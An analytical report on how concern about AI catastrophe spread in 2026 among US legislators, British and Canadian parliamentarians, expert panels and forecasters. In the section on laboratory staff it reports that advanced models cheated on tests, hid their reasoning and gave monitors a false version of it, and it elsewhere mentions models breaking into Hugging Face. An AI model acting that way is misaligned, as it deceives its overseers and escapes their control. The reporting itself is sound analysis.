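By early December, Congress had passed none of the September proposals, including the kill switch, the ban on superintelligence and the duty of care. A select committee would have to wait for the new Congress in January. A week after Coxon's post, Garekar (2026) had judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident, and nothing in the following eleven weeks contradicted this. The accord and the testing in the June executive order were both voluntary. Trump did sign one new AI order with legal force on 29 September, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

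## Counting the legislators who speak of AI catastrophe

The House caucus on AI safety had 26 founders in November 2026, but many more members of Congress had spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. People outside Congress published three counts of these members that year. The totals rose from about 20 in January to 162 in November, but each count used a different definition.

| Date | What put a member on the list | Who decided | Members | Share of Congress |
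|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Taking human-level AI seriously | Two language models | about 20 | 4% |
| Mid-2026 | Publicly discussing human-level AI or loss of control | An advocacy group | 39 | 7% |
| November 2026 | Statements taking catastrophic risk seriously | A language model, partly checked by hand | 162 | 30% |

### How the lists were made

The January search cost a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The search found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, which could mean that they had said nothing or that the search missed their statements.

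The published list names 21 legislators who take human-level AI seriously, but not all of them fear it. Five, all Republicans, worried only about losing a race to China, and for two more this was the main concern. Representative Nancy Mace said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Excluding these seven leaves 14, some of them borderline. Senator Chris Murphy feared mostly for jobs, democracy and people's spiritual lives, while Senator Mike Rounds was thinking of people who might use AI to create a pandemic.

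One House hearing shows how much such a list depends on judgement. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked a witness whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems. The January list includes Tokuda because of that question, with a note that the evidence was very limited. It does not include Representative Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

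The witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that tracks which legislators have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. By mid-2026 its tracker had found 39, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was reportedly doubling about every 5.5 months. Beall also spoke at a House roundtable in April 2026, where the Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article posted by Rep. Min's office. The group meets many legislators, so it is well placed to know who has spoken, but it also has an interest in reporting that its cause is spreading.

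The November count is Amram's tally, the AI Risk Record. Amram gave an A or a B, the top two grades, to the 42 senators and to 120 representatives in the next Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen got an A after saying that the most advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today". Chuck Schumer, whose 2023 framework put encouraging innovation first, got a B.

### The doubling calculation

If 39 members had spoken by 1 July and the number doubled every 5.5 months, about 69 would have spoken by mid-November, 4.5 months later (39 × 2^(4.5/5.5) ≈ 69). Amram counted 162. To reach that total, the number would have had to double every 2.2 months.

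The 5.5-month doubling time is doubtful as a long-run trend. Projected backwards from July 2026, it implies that about 0.2 members had spoken by January 2023, when the actual number was already a handful. Growth from five members to 39 over those three and a half years is one doubling about every 14 months. The 5.5-month rate must therefore describe a more recent period, and it can't last long, because it would reach all 535 members of Congress by the spring of 2028. At the 14-month rate, the forecast for mid-November would have been 49 instead of 69.

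Some of the excess over the trend is probably real. Solender reported that dozens of members called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post in September, and some of them must have been speaking about the danger for the first time. But several differences between the counts would have produced a gap even if nobody had said anything new.

The standard was looser in November. Catastrophic risk includes pandemics and cyberattacks that people cause with AI's help, so a member could earn a B without mentioning human-level AI or loss of control. The standard was also stricter in one way, because a member had to take the risk seriously, not just discuss it, but the broader subject probably had a larger effect. Amram also collects posts from X. Searching more sources turns up more old statements, so a member who first spoke in 2024 can appear to have started in 2026.

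The membership also changed, because Amram graded the next Congress, which includes people who won their seats in November and so could not have been on the July list. These new members had just finished a campaign in which voters cared about AI, so they had more reason than usual to discuss it.

Amram checked Claude's grading least in the House, which supplied three-quarters of the total. The reported number of representatives is 120. If T is the true number and Claude wrongly gave a top grade to a share f of the others, then 120 = T + f(435 − T). T is about 103 if f is 5%, and 85 if f is 10%. Claude may also have missed some members, which would make the true number higher than these estimates. The January list had seven senators and 14 representatives. In November the Senate total was six times as large and the House total almost nine times. Lenient grading in the House could explain its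 larger increase, or the House may have grown faster because it started with a smaller share of its members on the list.

Talk about China makes such mistakes more likely. Members of both parties often invoke the "race", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), and often in the language of disaster. Representative Andy Barr, talking about China's new coal-fired power plants, warned that the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race". A grader looking for alarm about AI could easily count remarks like this one. Roll Call also found that members use the race to justify very different policies.

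Finally, all three totals are stocks, so they would not have fallen even if Congress had gone quiet in October.

### What a comparable series would need

The cheapest way to make the counts comparable is to redo them retrospectively. Public statements are dated, so a researcher could collect them once and apply one written standard to everything said before 1 January 2026, then to everything said before 1 July, and so on. This would remove the differences in standard, grader and sources. The January search cost about $300, so money is not an obstacle.

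The series should track continuing members separately from newcomers, because an election can change the total without anyone changing their mind. It should also count loss of control, misuse by people and the race with China separately. Having two people independently grade a random sample of members from each chamber would give an error rate. A monthly count of distinct speakers should accompany the total. The AI Index's yearly totals of AI mentions in legislatures are too broad to replace this series.

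Amram updates the AI Risk Record weekly, so it could become a good time series from November 2026 onwards if the standard stays fixed. The largest swing of the year had happened by then, however. A similar project, DConAI, already charts support over time, but Amram thinks it has had less human checking.

### The party split

Republicans held just over half the seats in Congress in 2026. Their share of the legislators who spoke about AI varied widely by subject.

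| Group | Republicans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January list, all names | 10 of 21 | 48% |
| January list, without those mainly worried about China | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| May letter about Mythos and cyberattack | 19 of 35 | 54% |
| Mid-2026 count | 18 of 39 | 46% |
| August letter asking the Speaker for hearings | 0 of 19 | 0% |
| November caucus on AI safety | 7 of 26 | 27% |

Without the members who worried mainly about China, the January list goes from evenly split to having more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The near-even split in the mid-2026 count might shift the same way, because a member could get onto that list by wanting America to build human-level AI first. Who signed the letters also depends on who circulated them. Smalley considered seven Republicans in the caucus a notable number, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

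A change over time is easier to see in members' general attitude to AI than in their fear of catastrophe. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. All 24 members backed its 85 recommendations, according to Don Beyer, one of the Democrats. By about June 2026, among the members it could classify, NOTUS found nearly 70% of Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the other party's usual position. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, thought President Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had "really set things back in Congress".

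So the parties had already moved apart on regulation when the tracker showed little difference between them in how much they talked about human-level AI. These findings are compatible, because a Republican can speak about losing control of AI and still oppose regulating it.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Ten days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek then graded every member from AI sceptic to AI booster and concluded that partisan lines were blurring. NOTUS had found nearly the opposite four months earlier. Members may have changed their positions because of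 the summer's events and the coming election. But the two results don't establish a trend, because Newsweek also drew on voting records and covered every member, while NOTUS classified fewer than half.

### Britain and Canada

In Britain, one organisation asked legislators to sign the same text over a long period, which gives a much more consistent series. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began contacting British politicians in December 2024 with no supporters and no contacts in parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 were from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did the work, mostly by briefing politicians one at a time and then asking them to sign.

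The campaign grew steadily, by about eight supporters a month until 11 November 2025, when ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th, and by about six a month from then until May 2026. Most of the first 90 signed while governments were losing interest in AI safety, in the year of the Paris summit and the renaming of Britain's institute. No dramatic event explains their support, and the dramatic events of 2026 did not visibly speed up the growth. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the campaign still had "more than 125" supporters on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That may be a round number that nobody had updated, or ControlAI may have turned its attention to other work.

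About half of the politicians who were briefed and did not already support the campaign signed. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, so if each was with a different undecided politician, briefings would account for roughly 78 of the 125 names. The rest would have signed after an email or already supported the campaign. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably easier to persuade than those who decline, so the same success rate wouldn't hold across a whole parliament.

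lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest in recent British politics. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and openly says so. The ranking also depends on counting peers and devolved legislators. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months. On the other hand, the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a popular cause, and superintelligence was unfamiliar to most of the politicians ControlAI approached.

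A signature is also weak evidence of belief. The British text reports that experts and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Someone who doubted the risk of extinction could still sign because they wanted the regulation.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter with a more demanding request. They asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Three days before the letter, on 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for the ban, drafted by ControlAI. Coxon resigned the same day, so the resignation can't have prompted the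 bill, though it may have helped the letter attract signatures. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

In Canada, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, with one staff member leading the work. The Canadian statement goes further than the British one because it asks Canada to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names 12 individual supporters, including Liberals, Conservatives and independent senators, plus one MP who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives a total of more than 30 Canadian supporters, so the Bloc signature probably accounts for more than half of them.

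## Surveys of experts and leaders: how far their views move

Speeches and signatures are weak evidence of what influential people believe about AI. Asking them the same question more than once is a better way to find out whether they have changed their minds. Several organisations have done this with business and political leaders, AI researchers and skilled forecasters, though not with members of Congress. Estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive have changed a good deal, while estimates of how dangerous it is have changed much less. However, the main surveys of danger stop before 2026, when attention rose most.

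### The World Economic Forum's rankings

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations how severe they expected various global risks to be. They ranked "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. The category covers any serious harm from AI, not just catastrophe.

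AI ranked 6th on the ten-year horizon in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, then rose to 5th in 2026. On the two-year horizon, it ranked 29th, 31st and 30th in those three editions. The series starts in 2024 because the forum previously grouped AI with other technologies. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) ranks "Adverse tech advances" 8th on the ten-year horizon in 2022. Combining that figure with the later ones would make a change of category look like growing concern.

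Other risks moved much further in the same survey's rankings. In the 2026 edition, economic conflict between countries rose eight places over two years to first, and crime fell 14 places over ten years. Respondents' views on AI mostly stayed the same, even though they do change their minds about other risks from year to year.

The forum collects its answers in late summer and autumn and publishes them the following January. Respondents to the 2024 edition answered after the extinction statement but before the Bletchley summit, and respondents to the 2025 edition answered before Trump's re-election. Respondents to the 2026 edition answered after the Paris summit but before Mythos, the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation. The series covers the political retreat from AI safety fairly well, and leaders' long-term concern about AI didn't fall during that retreat. It has no data from before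 the 2023 rise. The edition due in January 2027 will be the first that can show the 2026 rise.

AI's low two-year rank probably understates near-term worry about it. The forum suggests respondents may see AI's harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking could choose cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th.

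In a separate question, respondents chose the single most important risk in 2026 itself. About 50 people, or 4%, chose AI, which put it 8th and in the top ten for the first time. Cyber insecurity came 9th with 3%, so the order could have been different if about a dozen people had changed their answers.

### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. These three surveys all asked for the probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer was 5% each time. AI Impacts added the questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment in 2022.

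In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, project lead Katja Grace gives good reasons to doubt that the medians are this stable because a small group of worried people answers every survey. The 2023 invitation described the survey's topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about these effects also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

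Researchers' views on timing moved much more. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved by only about a year, to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such dates depend heavily on wording. In the same 2023 survey, a question about automating every occupation gave a date of 2116. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than either date, because Grace's team kept the wording nearly identical.

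No published AI Impacts survey covers the years since 2023. The team ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the results were slow to appear. DismalScientist (2024) planned to extend the deadline of their prediction market on the next estimate of an extremely bad outcome until the results came out. So we can't tell from these surveys whether researchers grew calmer during the political retreat or more afraid in 2026.

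In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of campaigners. Judging by the AI Impacts results, it had spread well before 2026. The newer survey also asked about policy, and a researcher could come to support a slowdown without changing their estimate of the danger, for example because powerful AI now seemed closer.

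### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict the future, ran a tournament on existential risk to test whether argument changes people's minds. About half of the 169 participants were experts, and half were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They spent four months exchanging estimates and reasons, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

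The superforecasters and AI experts barely converged. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Individual estimates varied far more, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out seven people who answered zero.

The tournament ended just before ChatGPT's release, so it tested how arguments changed people's views when there was little new evidence. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to testing the effect of events, because it has surveyed many of the same people repeatedly since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which suggests that they take the work seriously.

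Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel again answered one of its first questions, on how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

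The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 in nine months. New evidence about AI may have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 failed to do, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. The panel was forecasting how large AI's effect will be, which is less divisive than extinction, and a very large effect can be good. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

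The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive, defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute reported no earlier answers to this question, so the 2050 date can't show whether experts' views have changed.

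Strictly speaking, the panelists were predicting what other panelists will come to believe. Readers of an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that one of its results came from the same kind of question and that the wording misrepresented what the forecasters had meant. The institute corrected it.

Some of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at most a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved its first, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The April survey was too early to reflect that result or the July break-ins.

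### How a steady average can hide movement

The average forecasts of the panel's experts and superforecasters each rose by less than half a level, partly because some people's decreases offset others' increases. Of the 264 people who answered the question both times, 15% (about 40) raised their forecast by more than one level, which is the distance between credit cards and electricity, and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, because people who answer a vague question nine months apart will give somewhat different numbers even if they haven't changed their minds.

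A change of respondents can also hide a change in views. Suppose 1,000 researchers each put the risk of extinction at 4%, and a year later each puts it at 6%. If 1,000 newcomers who put it at 2% also answer the second survey, the average is still 4%, although everyone who answered the first time is now more worried. AI Impacts had to allow for this in 2023, when it expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, and it found that the change made little difference to the answers on existential risk. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes the reverse problem, that a group forecast can change just because different people are forecasting, and therefore follows named individuals.

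Rounding matters most for the 5% figure. People tend to answer questions about extinction with numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a large block of respondents sits exactly on 5%. Grace's check for non-response bias shows how large that block is. She calculates that if the least worried people had dropped out or skipped questions, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th or 47.5th percentile, and both of those are also 5%. This is a good defence of the 2023 result, but a median that stays at 5% despite losing some of the least worried respondents would also stay there after a moderate rise in worry.

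The number of respondents who could raise their estimates without changing the median depends on how many already answer at or above the next round number. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. On the question at the low end of that range, another 12% of respondents could double their estimates from 5% to 10% and the median would stay the same. On the question at the high end, where slightly over half gave 10% or more, the median would halve if just a few respondents lowered their estimates from 10% to 5%.

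The mean responds to every answer, and it rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, but it gives great weight to the highest answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that answers to the version of the question about the next 100 years ranged from near zero to near certainty, with a mean of 14.4%. A more informative report would give the share of answers above fixed thresholds such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and show how answers changed among people who responded both times.

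### Laboratory staff

The people who build the most advanced models have rarely answered systematic surveys. Anthropic surveyed its employees in August 2026, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of US adults. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

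These questions are about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect jobs, so someone could give the highest possible answers whether they welcomed or feared that future. The survey also has only one round of staff answers, from 1,334 employees between 9 and 12 August, so it can't show whether staff views changed.

The public part does have a second round. The polling company put the same questions to a new sample of 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, after Coxon's post, according to a Korean summary of the study (Park 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*). The expectation of a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question, while the economic growth implied by the median respondent's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. The Navier–Stokes result, published the same day as Coxon's post, is the more obvious explanation for a change in expectations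 about scientific discovery.

Journalism provides most of the evidence about how dangerous AI companies' staff think AI is. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat on them, and the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

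The account is detailed and fits what several Anthropic researchers had said openly in September, but it can't establish how common the view is. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and two dozen people are few compared with the 1,334 who answered Anthropic's survey. "No longer" also implies a change of mind that nobody had measured. Anthropic collected its staff's views on jobs and science in four days, so it could have asked about danger just as easily. Asking employees the AI Impacts question anonymously every six months would show how far they differ from other researchers and whether their views are changing.

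### Timing and danger compared

The public's general concern about AI was also steady until the summer of 2026. In June 2025, 50% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 52% did in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Sampling error could explain the difference. The table shows these results alongside other repeated measurements, but the units differ, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

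| Group | Interval | Timing or capability | Danger or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 to 2023 | Machines better at every task: 2060 → 2047 | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment: 5% → 5% |
| Local US officials | 2022 to 2023 | not available | Expect a negative overall effect: 35% → 55% |
| Forum respondents | 2025 to 2026 editions | not available | Ten-year rank: 6th → 5th |
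| Panel experts | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | Impact by 2040: level 7.86 → 8.06 | not available |
| US adults, Pew | June 2025 to June 2026 | not available | More concerned than excited: 50% → 52% |
| US adults, Anthropic's study | August to September 2026 | Nobel-level discovery by 2030: 39% → 44% | not available |

The local officials, the group closest to politicians, are the exception on danger. The claim that beliefs about timing move more than beliefs about danger depends heavily on one year of answers from AI researchers, the only group in the table for which both were measured.

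*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when a few prominent forecasters, rather than a sample of experts, expect artificial general intelligence. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. One group in the collection, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had since become only slightly earlier. The forecasters' shifts matched changes in politicians' attention in 2023, 2025 and early 2026, but not in 2024, when governments were losing interest while forecasters were still moving their dates earlier.

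Researchers can change their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive without changing their estimates of its danger, because the two are only loosely connected. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives this century, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher raises the first from 85% to 90% after seeing ChatGPT and keeps the second at 6%. The product rises from 5.1% to 5.4%, and the researcher writes 5% both times. An earlier arrival should also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the second number. The median estimate of danger didn't move, which suggests that researchers saw some offsetting good news, didn't think the two answers through together, or gave rounded answers that hid the difference.

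A legislator has more reason to care about the date. A 5% risk is much harder to leave to a later Congress if it falls within ten years than if it is spread over a century. The September warnings were largely about how soon the danger might arrive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who has worked for many years on the danger of losing control of AI, now saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening "in the very near term".

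## What forecasters and prediction markets expected

Forecasters in one survey correctly expected public attention to AI to rise in 2025, but they overestimated the increase. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most of the questions were about AI's abilities, but one was about the percentage of Americans who would name the advancement of computers and technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's regular poll. The median forecast was 2%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the figure rose from roughly 0.4% when the survey opened to about 0.625%. The median forecast implied a fivefold increase, but the figure grew by about half.

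AI Digest's question is about the public rather than elites, but it is still the clearest test of whether anyone can forecast attention to AI, because AI Digest set the measure and the deadline in advance.

### Good on benchmarks, poor on attention

The same people were much better at forecasting scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score AI models. The table compares the median forecast with the simplest alternative, assuming nothing will change. Errors are in the units of each row.

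| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
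| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecaster was more accurate than an assumption of no change from the latest figure on the first six rows, usually by a wide margin. On public concern, the median forecaster's error was about eight times that of the no-change assumption.

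The FrontierMath row makes the group's forecasts look a little better than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, and people who answered after that gave much higher forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement was lower than the 24% o3 had already scored.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation fits revenue better than public concern. The survey's revenue figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, so respondents started from a number that was already too low. For public concern, they had monthly polls in which an average of 0.45% of people gave the technology answer between March and December 2024. A forecaster who extrapolated from those polls would have come close to the actual result.

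A better explanation is who the forecasters were. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. Of the 421, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave a similar outcome a 5% chance. People like these forecasters probably spend a lot of time with others who think about AI, and could easily overestimate how often everyone else thinks about it.

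The forecasters were mostly right about how capable AI would become, but they overestimated how quickly this would make the public rank AI above other problems. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to cause a sharp rise in attention during 2025. Epoch AI's analyst compares the group's mistake to a "technologist" overrating the importance of their own technology. However, the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, so it didn't exaggerate AI's importance in general.

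Rounding probably added to the error. The analyst suspects that many respondents chose a small, round number without thinking hard about it. The smallest whole number they could choose was 1%, which was 60% too high.

The group's forecasts of dangerous capabilities were no better than guessing. AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (which includes avoiding shutdown) and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions is a very small sample. Predicting swings in attention from incidents requires forecasting first the dangerous capability and then the reaction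 to it, and this group had trouble with both.

### Scoring a prediction market

Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money, had a market on the same question. A copy of Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* from 16 December 2024 gives these odds:

| Share naming technology | 0–0.2% | 0.21–0.5% | 0.51–1% | 1.01–2% | 2.01–5% | 5.01–10% | Over 10% |
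|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 16% | 10% | 8% |

The result, 0.625%, fell in the third range, to which the market had given an 18% probability. A common way to grade such forecasts is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, for certainty in the right answer, and all other scores are negative. The market scored ln(0.18) ≈ −1.71. Someone who knew nothing and gave equal probability to each of the seven ranges would have scored ln(1/7) ≈ −1.95.

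The difference of 0.23 means that the market did slightly better than equal odds, giving the true range about 1.26 times as much probability. Like the survey, the market leaned towards a figure above 1%, which it gave a 51% chance. It apparently had only three traders, so it is weak evidence of what a busy market would have predicted.

A trader who expected no change, but was not too sure of it, could have beaten the market. With 60% on the second range, where the figure already was, 25% on the third, which proved correct, and 15% on all the others together, this trader would have scored ln(0.25) ≈ −1.39. A trader who was almost sure of no change, and left only 2% for the third range, would have scored −3.91, far worse than giving every range equal probability, because the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily. The score also ignores how far a wrong range is from the correct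 one, so the market lost as much for each point of probability it put on 1.01–2% as for each point on "over 10%".

The winning range may have depended on a rounding rule. Gallup publishes whole percentages, with an asterisk for answers that a few people gave but round to zero. The market's rules used the average of the last four months. One month at 1% and three asterisks average exactly 0.625% if each asterisk counts as 0.5%. If each counted as 0.25%, the average would be 0.44% and the second range would have won. The market's score would barely have changed, but the cautious trader's would have improved from −1.39 to −0.51.

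Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for its July 2026 poll, so 1% represents about 12 people and an asterisk represents fewer than six. Random variation in who answers the phone can easily move the figure from one to the other.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one estimate, came closer than the survey. Its latest estimate for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%, still nearly twice the result. But its forecasters can revise their answers as polls come out, which the survey's respondents couldn't do after January.

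### Expectations for January 2028

Forecasters expected far more attention later in the decade. In June 2025 Metaculus opened *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question about the share of Americans who would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028. The estimate was 19.3% by early October 2025 and 11.7% in early July 2026.

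This drop of about two-fifths happened during the months when Mythos alarmed the White House and the banks. Participants gave reasons for a low figure that had little to do with AI itself: the public was focused on the economy, immigration and the government, technology answers had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of rapid progress, and even the biggest issues get modest scores. The number of forecasters also fell from 136 to 96, so a change in who was forecasting may explain part of the drop. The July estimate came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and before Coxon resigned, and no later value is known, so we can't tell whether the events of the summer and September changed forecasters' minds.

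The poll results had changed very little by September 2026. From November 2025 through that month, the share of respondents naming technology as the most important problem reached 1% in December, April, August and September, and rounded to zero in the other seven months. These figures come from Gallup's May results and the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The July interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the August and September readings both came after it. They may reflect a small real increase, but half a dozen respondents could have produced the change.

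The figure would have to double about every four and a half months to rise from 1% in September 2026 to 11.7% in January 2028. From late 2024 to late 2025, it grew at a rate that would double it in about 17 months. In September 2026, 11.7% would have put technology level with the economy in general (11%) and just behind inflation (13%). The earlier estimate of 19.3% would have put technology second only to complaints about the government.

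The Metaculus estimate isn't absurd, because answers to Gallup's question can change quickly after a large enough event. The figure for war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April, before dropping to 3% in July. But such a jump probably requires an event that affects people as a war does. The break-ins disclosed in July barely changed the technology figure. Gallup began its September interviews a week before Coxon resigned, so the September figure can show only part of any reaction.

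A question about rank can be much easier to satisfy. In December 2024, a related Manifold market gave a 51% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028. In August and September 2026, AI and abortion both stood at 1%, and in April technology was ahead of abortion. A bet that AI would match abortion could win without much rise in concern about AI, because few people name abortion either.

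### People worry more when a pollster mentions AI

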